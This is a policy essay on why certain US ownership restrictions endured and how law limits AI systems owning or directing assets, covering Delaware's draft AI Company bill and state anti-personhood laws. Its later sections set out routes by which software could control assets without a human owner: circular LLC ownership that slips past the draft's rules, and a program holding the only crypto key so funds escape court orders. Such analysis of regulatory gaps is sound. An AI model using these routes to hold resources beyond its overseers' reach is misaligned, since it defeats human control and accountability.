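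Ownership restrictions also differ from Stigler's examples because they limit who can buy the protected businesses, which helps explain the failures. Suppose a ban on foreign owners adds $10 million a year to a broadcaster's profits by keeping out competitors. At a 10 percent rate of return, that protection is worth $100 million. The broadcaster's owners should support the ban if a foreign buyer would pay $60 million more for the company than any American would, but oppose it if the foreign buyer would pay $150 million more.

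In several of the cases where restrictions failed, owners changed sides in roughly this way. Securities firms had defended Glass-Steagall, but by the late 1990s many wanted to combine with banks. Stockbrokers needed permanent capital more than they needed protection from outside owners. Broadcasters began to ask for foreign money in 2012, and the limit on it weakened soon afterwards. Employees defend restrictions more steadily because they have no stake to sell. The pilots' unions opposed foreign control of airlines even when United and Delta wanted to relax the rule.

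### Supporters with other motives

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a kind of alliance he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans. On this view, a restriction should last while it has both moral and commercial supporters and weaken when it loses either group.

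For most of their history, all four restrictions that lasted had support from people who benefited financially and from people who agreed with them on principle. Community bankers want to keep retailers out of banking, for example, and so do critics of concentrated economic power who own no bank. But most of the restrictions that failed had both kinds of support too. The ban on corporate medicine protected doctors' incomes, and many people believed it protected patients.

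Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, is an awkward case for the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory because it involved both of the groups the theory is named after but did not last. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, report that 32 states had passed dry laws before the states ratified the national ban in 1919. Its opponents in Congress had argued mainly that nobody could enforce it. The country repealed it 14 years after ratification. Broad moral support did not keep the ban in place, though the alliance was lopsided because bootleggers could hardly lobby openly.

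Broadcasting fits the theory better. Once station owners wanted foreign capital, the main remaining argument for the limit was the old one about propaganda and security. The FCC then turned the limit into a review of each investor, which is roughly how a regulator would address a security concern. That moral argument was enough to keep some kind of rule in place, but not a fixed cap.

### Licences and treaties

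A rule is easier to enforce if people can lose their livelihood for breaking it. If this explained durability, restrictions backed by a licence should outlast the others. Lawyers, airlines, broadcasters and banks can all lose the permission they need to operate. But banks needed charters under Glass-Steagall, and doctors need licences as much as lawyers do, so licensing alone doesn't explain why some restrictions lasted and others didn't.

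The threat of losing a licence seems to affect how a restriction fails more than whether it fails. People who could lose their licence seldom break the rule openly. Instead, they pay advisers to design a structure that complies with it, which is how doctors and lawyers came to use management services organizations (MSOs). The New York Stock Exchange's threat was weaker because the brokerage firm DLJ could leave and keep trading, and the exchange soon changed its rule.

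Treaties apply to only one of the four restrictions that lasted, and they don't explain why the American cap on foreign ownership of airlines covers airlines that fly only domestic routes. An agreement between governments protects a restriction if the partners punish whoever opens up first, but undermines it if they reward opening up. American states opened their banking markets partly because doing so gave their own banks access to other states, and a trade agreement led the FCC to welcome foreign investors in telephone carriers.

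### Closing gaps and granting exceptions

Investors have a strong reason to look for gaps in any restriction that costs them money. If restrictions last because lawmakers close these gaps, we would expect lawmakers to have closed gaps in the restrictions that lasted and done little about gaps in those that failed.

Restrictions mostly lasted where lawmakers closed the gaps in them. Congress closed three gaps in the separation of banking and commerce, and it wrote "actual control" into the airline statute in 2003. By contrast, after a short moratorium in 1987, Congress let the Federal Reserve keep raising the limit on banks' securities affiliates, and most states let management services organizations take over the business side of medicine for decades. Broadcasting is an exception. Its limit held until 2013 without Congress closing any gaps, because the FCC hardly ever granted an exemption.

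Saying that a restriction lasted because someone kept closing its gaps is close to circular, because closing the gaps is almost what lasting means. A more useful question is why lawmakers acted when they did. They usually acted early, when few firms had used the gap and an organised group was complaining about it. Colorado's trial lawyers and its Chamber of Commerce complained about Arizona's law firm licences before many local firms depended on them. If a gap stays open long enough, the firms that use it start to lobby for it. Industrial loan companies were tiny when Congress exempted them in 1987, but now they have a trade association.

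Exceptions can help a restriction survive by satisfying its most powerful opponent, as the FCC's 1995 decision for Fox may have done. An exception for existing holders can turn an opponent into a supporter. A company that kept its thrift after 1999 owned something its commercial competitors could no longer buy, so it would have lost an advantage if the restriction had been repealed.

That works only if newcomers can't use the exception. Any bank holding company could apply for a securities affiliate after 1987, any commercial firm can apply for an ILC, and any broadcaster can petition the FCC. Each approval became a precedent for the next applicant, and in all three cases the exception grew until it threatened the rule. The District of Columbia's exception for non-lawyers who work in a law firm is also open to newcomers, but it has stayed small, probably because it excludes passive investors,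 who have most of the money.

### The difficulty of repeal

Old restrictions may last simply because Congress rarely repeals anything. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, a study of repeals since 1877, counts 89 major repeals in 135 years, or 1.3 for each two-year Congress. In *Undoing Past Policies*, the political scientist Jordan Ragusa describes how he and Nathaniel Birkhead compared every bill introduced over 60 years and found that repeals were less likely to pass than new laws, amendments, reauthorisations or spending bills.

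Ragusa explains this partly by what legislators can offer each other. A new bill can include something for everyone whose vote it needs, but a repeal mostly offers a return to the earlier law. By the time a repeal is proposed, the law's beneficiaries have organised, and the party that passed it wants to deny its rivals a victory. That party's votes often matter, since research by Frances Lee and James Curry, reported in Maryland Today's *Majority Party Rules?*, found that the laws Congress passes are as bipartisan as ever.

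Public anger doesn't make repeal much easier. Mayhew and Yan identify three major drives since 1900 to repeal domestic measures, and only the one against Prohibition succeeded. Between 1948 and 1980, Democratic platforms called nine times, without success, for repealing all or part of the Taft-Hartley Act, which restricted labour unions.

If this were the main reason restrictions last, the ones that a small body can drop should have ended first. The stock exchange did drop its rule quickly, after a vote of its governors. But most states have kept Rule 5.4, even though a majority of the judges on a state's highest court can drop it.

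The difficulty of legislating also weakens restrictions. Stephenson (2013), in *Does Separation of Powers Promote Stability and Moderation?*, points out that requiring more bodies to agree makes a law harder to pass and harder to repeal. The same bodies must also approve any law that closes a gap in a restriction. Congress's slowness therefore protects the ILC exemption as well as the separation of banking and commerce, and it protects a restriction's wording much better than its effect. Ragusa gives the example of 2017, when Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act but cut its penalty for having no insurance to zero.

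### Studies of how long laws last

Political scientists have studied the survival of laws with the kind of hazard model that Kroszner and Strahan used for state banking rules.

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied when Congress amended significant federal laws. A law was more likely to change if different parties had controlled Congress and the presidency when it passed, or if the House and Senate had been ideologically far apart. Later political conditions and court decisions also mattered. They argue that a strong, united coalition can write the law it wants and protect it from later change, although one might expect a law with support from both sides to be safer. A report on a follow-up project, published on the research-grant site Grantome, again found that laws passed under divided government were amended sooner. Maltzman, Mark and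 colleagues (2014), in *Stepping on Congress*, found that courts were also more likely to take up such laws.

Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, studied federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003 and found that Congress often restructures or ends them, contrary to the common view that such programmes last forever. Congress was most likely to do so when its party make-up differed greatly from that of the Congress that created the programme.

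Neither finding predicts well which restrictions lasted. Democrats controlled Congress and the presidency when Glass-Steagall passed in 1933, the broadcasting limit in 1934, and the 75 percent airline rule in 1938. Of the three, only Glass-Steagall did not last. The Bank Holding Company Act passed under divided government in 1956, and Congress amended it repeatedly, as Maltzman and Shipan would expect. But the main amendments made the separation of banking and commerce stricter. Their study counts a strengthened law as changed, so it measures whether a law stayed as it was passed, not whether its restriction lasted.

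The Republican majority that took over Congress in 1995 provides a better test of political change as an explanation. Ragusa and Birkhead found that repeals become more common when the majority party is united and has just returned to power after a long absence, a pattern charted for 1877 to 2012 in LSE (2015). Ragusa cites this majority as a good example and Glass-Steagall as one of the laws it repealed. But the same majority kept the broadcasting limits in 1996, left the airline cap alone, and tightened the separation of banking and commerce in the act that repealed Glass-Steagall. The change of party created an opportunity for repeal, but it does not explain why Congress repealed only one of the four restrictions.

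Ragusa also reports that repeal is most likely in a law's first ten years and much less likely afterwards, because the law becomes entrenched. The pattern could also arise because fragile laws tend to be repealed early, leaving mostly sturdy ones. If 50 fragile laws each have a 10 percent chance of repeal every year and 50 sturdy ones each have a 1 percent chance, the average chance starts at 5.5 percent. After 20 years, only about 6 fragile laws and 41 sturdy ones remain, and the average has fallen to 2.2 percent, even though no law has become harder to repeal. A restriction's age may therefore show that it was sturdy from the start, and a new restriction won't necessarily become safer by surviving its first decade.

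### Whether investors already had what they wanted

The least flattering explanation is that nobody pushed very hard against the restrictions that lasted. Suppose owning a business outright is worth $100 million to an investor, and a lawful substitute is worth $85 million for the same outlay. The investor would gain only $15 million from ending the rule, so a $20 million lobbying campaign would lose money even if it were certain to succeed.

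This explanation fits airlines well. A foreign airline can get connecting passengers through an alliance, and a financial investor can lend money or buy non-voting shares. Carmakers have long lent to their customers through finance companies, so an ILC mainly offers them cheaper funding. DLJ, by contrast, had no good substitute for permanent capital, and the exchange dropped its rule soon after DLJ challenged it.

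The belief that a rule will last can reduce the pressure to repeal it. According to the project description on Grantome, people won't invest in complying with a law they expect to change. If they expect it to last, they should be more willing to invest, and then they have less to gain from repeal. For example, repeal is worth less to two airlines once they have spent ten years building an alliance around the ownership cap.

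But investors have made large sacrifices to get what substitutes don't provide. Ford waited years for approval of its bank, Murdoch changed his citizenship, and Virgin gave up the chief executive it had chosen. Banks that already had securities affiliates kept asking for more. Weak pressure helps explain some quiet periods, such as the late 2010s for airlines, but it doesn't explain why the airline cap survived the early 1990s, when American airlines badly needed capital.

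Substitutes also differ in how much they undermine the rule's purpose. A loan or a non-voting share usually gives an outsider income from a business but leaves most decisions to someone else. If the rule is meant to keep outsiders from directing the business, such a substitute reduces the pressure for repeal without weakening the rule much. The MSOs in medicine gave investors both the profits and much of the control, so the ban remained law but failed to serve its purpose.

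### The eight restrictions compared

The entries below are judgments, and several could reasonably go the other way.

| Restriction | Outcome | Did protected businesses still gain? | Public-interest support | Licence at risk | Treaty or reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking and commerce | Lasted, with a growing gap | Yes: community banks fear large retailers | Yes: fear of concentrated power | Yes: bank charter | None |
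| Law firms | Lasted in most states | Mostly: trial lawyers do, but some partners want to sell | Yes: lawyers' independence | Yes: each lawyer's own | None |
| Airlines | Lasted | Mostly: strong airlines did, weak ones wanted capital | Yes: military and security | Yes: airline certificate | Protects the cap on foreign routes |
| Broadcasters | Lasted until 2013, now mainly a review | Not since about 2012: owners want foreign capital | Yes: fear of propaganda | Yes: station licence | None |
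| Commercial and investment banking | Repealed | No: each side wanted to buy the other | Weakened by research in the 1990s | Yes: bank charter | None |
| Bank branches | Repealed | Less and less: technology eroded local monopolies | Some: distrust of distant banks | Yes: bank charter | Rewarded states that opened up |
| Stock exchange firms | Repealed | No: brokers needed capital | Some: keeping criminals out | Weak: firms could trade elsewhere | None |
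| Corporate medicine | Emptied in many states | Divided: many doctors sold | Yes: doctors' independence | Yes: each doctor's own | None |

The remaining features concern the law itself and what investors could get without changing it.

| Restriction | Did anyone close the gaps? | Exceptions | Who can repeal it | Investors' best substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking and commerce | Yes, three times, but not for ILCs | Closed to newcomers, except ILCs | Congress | A finance company without deposits |
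| Law firms | Partly: three states since 2025 | Few and narrow | Each state's highest court | An MSO with a flat fee |
| Airlines | Yes: control test in 2003 | None above 25% of votes | Congress | Alliances, loans, non-voting shares |
| Broadcasters | No: the FCC loosened its practice | Fox alone among large broadcasters, then open to all | Congress | Loans |
| Commercial and investment banking | No, after a short moratorium | Open to all bank holding companies | Congress | An affiliate with limited underwriting |
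| Bank branches | Rarely | Varied by state | Each state, then Congress | Separate banks under one owner |
| Stock exchange firms | Not for public ownership | None for public shareholders | The exchange | Little that was permanent |
| Corporate medicine | Rarely before Oregon's 2025 law | Wide, especially for hospitals | Each state | An MSO with a friendly doctor |

Almost every restriction in the table had public-interest support and put a licence at risk if it was broken. These features may help a restriction last, but they can't explain why some lasted and others didn't. Only Congress could repeal three of the restrictions that lasted, but the same was true of Glass-Steagall. Investors had a good substitute under some of the restrictions that failed as well as some that lasted.

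The column on protected businesses matches the outcomes best, followed by the column on gaps. The timing in broadcasting supports this pattern, although the case looks like an exception, because the limit weakened after the owners began to oppose it. The two columns probably describe parts of the same process. Businesses that still profit from a rule watch for gaps and complain about them, as Virgin America's competitors did, and they stop complaining when they want to use the gaps themselves.

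### How far to trust the comparison

Eight cases are too few to test eight explanations. If someone filled in yes or no for every feature by tossing a coin, a given column would match the outcomes with at most one exception about 3.5 percent of the time. At least one of the eight columns would match that well about 25 percent of the time, so a good match in one column could easily be luck.

The cases aren't independent. All eight are American and three concern banks. Congress decided what to do about both Glass-Steagall and the thrift gap in the same act, and lawyers copied their main workaround from doctors. Several causes also coincided. In the 1990s, technology, lobbying, research and a general preference for deregulation all favoured larger banks with fewer restrictions.

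Hindsight is a more serious problem, because the main evidence that stockbrokers no longer gained from their rule is that they voted to drop it. If the exchange's governors had refused to let DLJ sell shares to the public, one could easily argue that fixed commissions made protection from outside owners too valuable to give up. The classification of broadcasting can be manipulated in the same way, since counting its restriction as one that failed would make the two best columns fit the outcomes better. Kroszner and Strahan avoided much of this problem by measuring small banks' share of assets before each state changed its law. Nobody has done the same for law firms or airlines.

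Even a sound explanation of why some rules lasted would not show that they are good rules. A rule can last because it enriches the people it protects, while one that serves the public may have no defenders if it makes nobody richer. Ragusa and Birkhead found little sign that Congress repeals laws because they work badly. Kroszner and Strahan's results suggest the same for state branching limits.

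## The law on AI systems owning and directing assets

American law keeps AI systems from owning assets but does little to stop them from directing assets that somebody else owns. In the terms used for airlines and law firms, it restricts ownership but barely restricts control. Several states have recently written the ownership restriction into statute. Delaware officials have drafted a bill that would let an AI agent legally manage a company.

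### What an AI system can do with other people's money

*Legal personhood* is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, such as owning property and being sued. Humans have it, and statutes give it to companies. No American statute gives it to software, so an AI system can't hold *title* to (legally own) anything. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court refused to treat an AI system as the author of a picture, partly because a copyright belongs first to the work's author and a machine can't own property.

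This rule does not limit who or what makes the decisions. *Asset authority* is the power of an AI system to own, hold, spend or direct assets without a human approving each act. A company can grant a program all of these powers except ownership by giving it account details and an instruction. Suppose a wholesaler lets an agent spend up to $50,000 a week on stock without approval, and the agent orders 2,000 kettles at $15 each. The wholesaler owns the kettles and owes the supplier $30,000, just as if an employee had placed the order. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which programs can form a binding contract even if no human reviewed the terms.

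The company is also responsible for the program's mistakes. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The ruling doesn't bind American courts, but an American company would have trouble making the same argument, since its chatbot isn't a legal person either.

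Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, shows how much authority an owner can already delegate to an AI. It opened in April 2026 as an experiment in how much of a retail business AI can manage on its own. An AI agent called Luna handles inventory, pricing and daily operations, and hires the employees (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Luna can't own the stock or owe wages, so those rights and duties belong to the shop's owner, who can take back Luna's authority at any time.

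Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Delaware committee that studied AI agents, said in June that Morgan Stanley already gives such agents access to stock trading platforms, Spotlight Delaware reported. He also said no party is clearly accountable when an agent's transactions go wrong. That claim is doubtful when a bank uses an agent to trade for itself, because the bank is the obvious party to sue. It is more plausible when one company builds the agent, another runs it and a customer instructs it, since each can blame the others.

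### State laws against AI personhood

At least four states have enacted the default rule as a statute.

| State | Bill | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | House Bill 720 (2022) | AI may not receive personhood |
| North Dakota | House Bill 1361 (2023) | "Person" in state law excludes AI |
| Utah | House Bill 249 (2024) | Government bodies may not grant or recognise legal personhood for AI |
| Tennessee | Senate Bill 837 and House Bill 849 (2026) | "Person" in state law excludes AI, software and machines |

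Tennessee's bill became law on April 28, 2026, after a 93 to 2 vote in the House, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*. The original version also defined "natural person" as a living member of the human species. LegiList's *SB 837* records that the Senate replaced that version with a single clarification that "person" does not include AI, algorithms, software, hardware or machines.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* counts at least nine states that have introduced or enacted laws against recognising AI as conscious or as a person. Oklahoma's House passed such a bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026, and its sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming their accidents on AI. In other states, AI was not the main concern. After the city of Everett voted to give a river legal rights, a bill in Washington State covered AI along with weather and astronomical objects.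 The Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals, is challenging Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers.

None of the four enacted laws restricts what a company may let an AI system do. As introduced, the Tennessee General Assembly's bill, *An Act to amend Tennessee Code Annotated, Title 1*, defined "person" to include a company but not AI. A Tennessee company with one human shareholder could therefore put $10 million in an account and tell an AI agent to buy flats and rent them out. The agent would choose the buildings and negotiate the prices, and the company would hold title. The shareholder could ignore the business for a year without breaking the personhood law, because this arrangement doesn't require the agent to be a legal person.

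Ohio's House Bill 469 and Missouri's Senate Bill 859 would expressly declare that an AI system can't own or hold title to property. This mostly restates the default rule, since the owner of an AI-managed account is already a person or a company. Ohio's bill would also declare that no AI system is conscious, but this has little to do with property, since companies own property without being conscious. The Regulatory Review listed bills in both states as pending in 2026.

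Another clause in the Ohio bill would change more, by barring AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers of a company. But this restriction on control would cover only formal appointments. A company could still appoint a human manager who approves whatever an AI system proposes, much as investors in medicine use a friendly doctor who owns a practice on paper.

Delaware took a different approach in a 2026 law that bars nonhuman entities, including AI systems, from holding nursing or medical licences, whoever owns the system or the hospital. This kind of rule works for occupations that already require a licence. Managing an ordinary company doesn't require one, so a state that wanted to keep AI out of that job would need a new restriction.

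### Delaware's draft bill

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated June 2, would create a type of company managed by an AI agent, called the *Artificial Intelligence Company* (AIC). It defines an agent as software that makes decisions and acts towards set goals without routine human supervision. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, had earlier told a state commission that an agent could be used to raise money or buy companies. But she thought an agent probably couldn't start an ordinary limited liability company (LLC), because Delaware's rules include several "human touches", Government Technology reported.

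An AIC could have any lawful purpose except banking. Its agent could sign contracts, buy and sell property, and decide to pay profits to the owner. The agent would have to keep a signed record of every action. The law would presume that the agent intended its actions and any consequences a reasonable person would have foreseen. Courts could then apply rules that depend on intent, such as those on fraud, without deciding whether software has intentions.

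The secretary of state promoted the plan with John Nay, whose company Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership developing it. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) wrote that an AIC could sue at its agent's direction, but under the draft only the AIC's owner may start a lawsuit in its name to enforce its rights.

Each AIC would have exactly one owner, which the draft calls its member. The member must be an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC, and it can't be another AIC. The member may replace or retrain the agent or dissolve the company. If the AIC loses its agent, the member must run the business itself and appoint a new agent within 30 days. An AIC without a member must close.

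At first, AICs could exist only in a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised trial in which the state can suspend some of its rules. The draft lets individuals own AICs, but none could do so during the trial because only Delaware entities may apply. Applicants may ask for exemptions from particular state laws or licensing requirements, but the agency that enforces a rule can refuse to waive it.

A committee would approve applications. Its ten voting members would be the secretary of state, the attorney general, the chief justice, the chair of the state's AI commission, four people chosen by the governor and two chosen by the secretary. The secretary could suspend an AIC immediately and order it dissolved, on grounds as broad as harm to the state's interests. The owner could appeal to the committee but could not challenge the committee's decision in court. These powers are much stronger than those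 of state bars over a law firm's investors, though the officials who would use them also want the trial to succeed.

The sandbox would last 30 months, each test could last at most 24, and the act would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it.

The draft allows tests only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity, and its definition of "entity" excludes individuals. Read literally, this means AICs could deal only with businesses and other organisations, so a shop like Andon Market could not become an AIC. The drafters may not have intended this, since they require AICs to tell counterparties how to make consumer complaints.

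### Who pays when an AIC fails

John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the bill's principal drafter, says the main incentive to form an AIC is protection from liability. The member would generally not owe the AIC's debts. In return, the member would have to start the AIC with enough cash or short-term securities and keep it adequately capitalised.

To pass that test, an AIC must be able to pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its business. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum that the secretary of state sets, and it must hold at least the same minimum in cash or short-term securities. If the minimum were $100,000, an AIC with $900,000 of assets and $750,000 of debts would meet the assets requirement. But if it held only $60,000 in cash and short-term securities, it would fail the test overall. The draft gives no figure for the minimum, so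 nobody can yet say how much protection it would offer.

The draft is unclear about whether the member must cover large losses. Suppose a customer wins a $3 million judgment against an AIC worth $150,000. The member has a duty to add money whenever the company is undercapitalised, and creditors may enforce that duty, which suggests that the member must pay. But another clause protects the member from liability for the company's debts, even "by way of contribution". A court would have to decide which clause takes priority.

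Even if the customer won that argument, she might not be able to collect from a human with money. Every member in the sandbox would be an entity, and most of those entities' owners would have limited liability. If a founder puts $300,000 into an LLC and the LLC puts half of it into an AIC, the customer can normally collect no more than about $300,000. To reach the founder's own savings, she would usually have to show that the founder personally did something wrong or persuade a court to disregard the LLC.

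A member is also liable if it uses the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or lets it do business that the member should have known was outside its stated purpose. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, still called the liability shield excessively generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

### The humans behind the member

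The draft does not require officials to trace who owns the member. A Delaware LLC qualifies whether its owner is a local engineer, a foreign fund or another company. By contrast, the Department of Transportation traced the money behind Virgin America's main shareholder.

The ban on one AIC owning another covers only direct ownership. The committee could approve a founder's LLC, which then forms an AIC. If the AIC's stated purpose is broad enough, it could later buy the LLC from the founder. The LLC would still be the AIC's only member, so the ownership rules would appear satisfied, but the two companies would own each other and no human would own either. The AIC's public certificate would not change, because it names only the member.

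The circular ownership would also weaken the capital requirement. If the AIC ran short of money, the duty to add more would fall on an LLC that the AIC itself owned.

Officials could stop this because they may impose extra conditions on applicants, inspect records and dissolve an AIC that harms the public interest. A human must serve as the member's representative, but that person need not own anything. The draft would be stronger if it also barred any member that an AIC owns or controls, and made members report changes in their own ownership. Outsiders would have trouble spotting a circle because the draft exempts from public disclosure the records that companies submit to the sandbox's officials.

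### Where the Delaware bill stands

On November 19, 2026, Quinn reported that nobody had yet introduced the bill. Spotlight Delaware expected it to reach the legislature in 2027. The bill would need the votes of three fifths of the members of each chamber because it imposes a tax or licence fee.

That tax is $1,000 a year for each AIC. Taxes and fees on companies registered in Delaware bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit" to those revenues, and she hopes to make AICs permanent if the trial goes well. Delaware's interest is an example of *charter competition*, in which states or countries try to attract company registrations by offering permissive law.

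The bill has drawn opposition in Washington. On October 26, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. According to TechSpot, Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. The letter can't stop Delaware from passing the bill, but a federal statute could override it.

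### Bayern's companies without human owners

In the 2010s Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that existing company law might already let software control assets with no human owner. One version of his technique uses two LLCs:

1. A founder forms company A and company B and is the only member of each.
2. She writes an operating agreement, the contract that governs an LLC, for each company. It requires the company to act as a particular program decides.
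3. She makes A a member of B and B a member of A.
4. She withdraws from both companies.

A and B now own each other. The program still isn't a legal person, but it directs two companies that are, and they can hold title to a building or sue a tenant. The second company is there so that each company always has a member, because many states' laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days.

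A court might reject the arrangement. It could hold that legislators meant an LLC to have some owner outside the circle, or that an operating agreement has little legal effect when nobody independent remains to enforce it. The companies would also face a practical obstacle, because American banks must generally identify a human who controls a company before they open an account for it. Someone could agree to be named and then do nothing, but the bank would still have a person to contact.

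No court appears to have ruled on a pair of companies like this, so the technique remains a legal theory. Nay, who co-wrote a 2023 essay in *Science*, says it argued that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. That argument does not show that a court would uphold such a company, and Nay's company now has an interest in AI-run companies. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki went further, forecasting that competition among states to charter companies would keep them from closing the gap.

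The AIC draft blocks the simplest version of Bayern's technique, because AICs can't own each other directly. Placing an ordinary LLC between them restores the circular ownership.

### Blockchain organisations and software-held keys

A *decentralised autonomous organisation* (DAO) keeps its money and voting rules in programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Typically, holders of the DAO's tokens vote on a payment, and the program sends it automatically if enough of them agree. Wyoming recognises DAOs as limited liability companies and the Marshall Islands gives them legal status, according to Mentat's *The human-optional corporation*. Both legal systems still assume that humans are involved somewhere.

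Courts have mostly dealt with decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) by looking for a group of people to hold responsible. In 2023 a federal judge in California ruled against Ooki DAO, which had taken over an online trading platform from its founders. The judge treated it as an unincorporated association, and therefore as a person that the commodities regulator could sue. The DAO did not defend itself, so the ruling is weaker authority than a contested one. The case also involved human token holders, so it does not settle what a court would do if an AI system held most of the tokens.

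Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots would run. Mentat reports that it would need no human shareholder, owner or director. Delaware's draft still requires an owner.

Cryptocurrency offers a way to control assets without forming a company. Spending bitcoin requires signing the transaction with a *private key*, a secret number that works like a password. The network checks the signature, not the signer's identity, so a program can generate a key and spend the money as easily as a person can. Some secure hardware can hide a program's memory, including any key stored there, from the computer's operator.

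For example, a developer could send $10,000 of cryptocurrency to such a program and keep no copy of its key. The program could then rent computing power and pay for services without her help. The law would probably still treat the money as hers, unless she had given it away or abandoned it. But if a court ordered her to hand it over, she couldn't. Officials could find the computer and switch it off, but if the only key was lost, the money would be lost too.

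This works only for assets that people will transfer without asking who the owner is. A program with a key can pay a supplier who accepts cryptocurrency, but it can't register a house in its own name. It would need a company for that, so software-held keys and Bayern's technique could work well together.

Programs on blockchains already hold and transfer large sums under fixed rules, but courts have hardly considered what happens when an AI system holds the only key. The closest major case is *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), which concerned sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. The service included programs that nobody could alter or prevent people from using any longer. A federal appeals court held that these programs were not "property" that the Treasury could block, because nobody could own them. The case involved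 no AI, and it concerned the programs rather than the users' money. But the sanctions law applied only to property in which a foreign person or country had an interest, and the court would not extend it to software without an owner.

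## Whether limits on AI asset authority share the durable features

Bans on AI systems owning property will probably last because they barely restrict businesses. A company can own the property and let an AI system make the decisions. A limit on AI systems' control of assets would face more commercial pressure because it would block something many businesses want to do. It would also start without businesses that profit from the rule and lawmakers who close its gaps, the two features that best distinguished the restrictions that lasted.

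### A human-owned company directed by an AI agent

Suppose a woman owns all the shares of a company that buys, repairs and resells used laptops. She is its president and only director. She rents an AI agent from a software supplier, and the agent decides every purchase, including the seller and the price. She can switch it off at any time but has never overruled it.

Now suppose a law restricted AI systems in the way American law restricts foreigners in aviation or retailers in banking.

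| Test | What it examines | Would it notice the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| 25% cap on votes | Who holds the shares | No |
| Bank test of controlling influence | Votes, board seats, contracts and influence over management | Partly: it might catch the agent's supplier |
| Airline test of actual control | Anything that shows who directs the company | Yes, but it might still clear the company |

The agent holds no shares, so the company would comply with a share cap even if the cap were zero.

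The bank test covers influence over management, and an agent that chooses every purchase has a lot of influence. But officials use that test to identify companies that control banks, and the agent isn't a company, so they would look behind it and find its supplier. Under the Federal Reserve's 2020 rule, even an investor with less than 5 percent of a bank's votes may not have a contract to manage the bank. If the supplier runs the agent on its own servers and can change how it chooses laptops, the rental looks much like a management contract. Treating the supplier as the one in control could be useful, because a supplier whose agents buy for 10,000 companies has far more power than any one of the agents.

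The airline statute requires citizens to fill most senior posts. A similar rule requiring humans in those posts would bar an agent from serving as president, but here the owner has that title. The result of the actual control test is harder to predict. Most of the factors officials look for, such as loans, vetoes and equity, are ties to an outside investor, and the agent has none. But officials also consider the whole situation, and they would see that the agent decides everything the company buys.

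The laptop company would fail the Department of Transportation's old standard, which barred even a "semblance" of foreign control. The looser standard proposed in 2006 would have let owners delegate decisions they could take back, and the company would pass it because its owner can switch the agent off. Lawmakers who borrowed the test would have to decide whether control means making decisions or being able to take them back.

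The choice greatly affects costs. A rule that the owner must keep an off-switch costs her nothing. If the agent makes 3,000 purchases a week and a human must review each one for two minutes, the work would take 100 hours a week, or $156,000 a year at $30 an hour. She might instead pay someone to click "approve" every ten seconds, which would take about eight hours a week. The company would then comply only formally, as a medical practice with a "friendly" doctor does with the ban on corporate medicine.

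### Owners who choose to delegate

The older limits mostly stopped outsiders from buying in. A purchase of shares has a date, a price and often a filing, and a regulator can review it before it happens. At the laptop company, the agent could gain authority without any such purchase. The owner might let it reorder cheap parts in January, buy single laptops in March and negotiate bulk contracts by the summer, and no single step would look like a takeover.

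The closest older cases involve doctors and lawyers who signed contracts with management services organizations (MSOs). They too wanted the arrangement, and the restrictions on outside ownership and control of their practices lost much of their effect.

Competitors are also less likely to complain about delegation. Virgin America's rivals paid lawyers because the rule could keep a competitor out of their market. A rival of the laptop company would probably copy its delegation instead of challenging it.

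But a rule that owners must keep the power to replace an agent they delegate to is easier to sustain, because owners usually want that power anyway in case the agent buys badly. Virgin and News Corp, by contrast, wanted lasting rights in the businesses they financed.

The power can still fade without anyone giving it up. After three years, the owner may no longer know her suppliers or employ anyone who can price a laptop. Switching off the agent would then mean closing the company. An official could test her control by asking her to run the business without the agent for a week.

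### The features that AI limits have and lack

| Feature | Do AI limits have it now? | Could they have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Organised beneficiaries | Many moral supporters, few businesses that profit | In part, where a licensed profession would lose work |
| A licence at stake | Only in occupations that already need one | Yes for owners and suppliers, but not for the AI system |
| Reciprocity between jurisdictions | No | Yes, most plausibly through banking standards |
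| A visible violation | No | In part, through registration and digital certificates |
| Lawmakers who close gaps | Interested lawmakers, but the main gap is open | Yes, and more easily before many firms depend on the gap |
| Tolerable exemptions | None yet; Delaware's trial would be one | Yes, if the law limits their total size |

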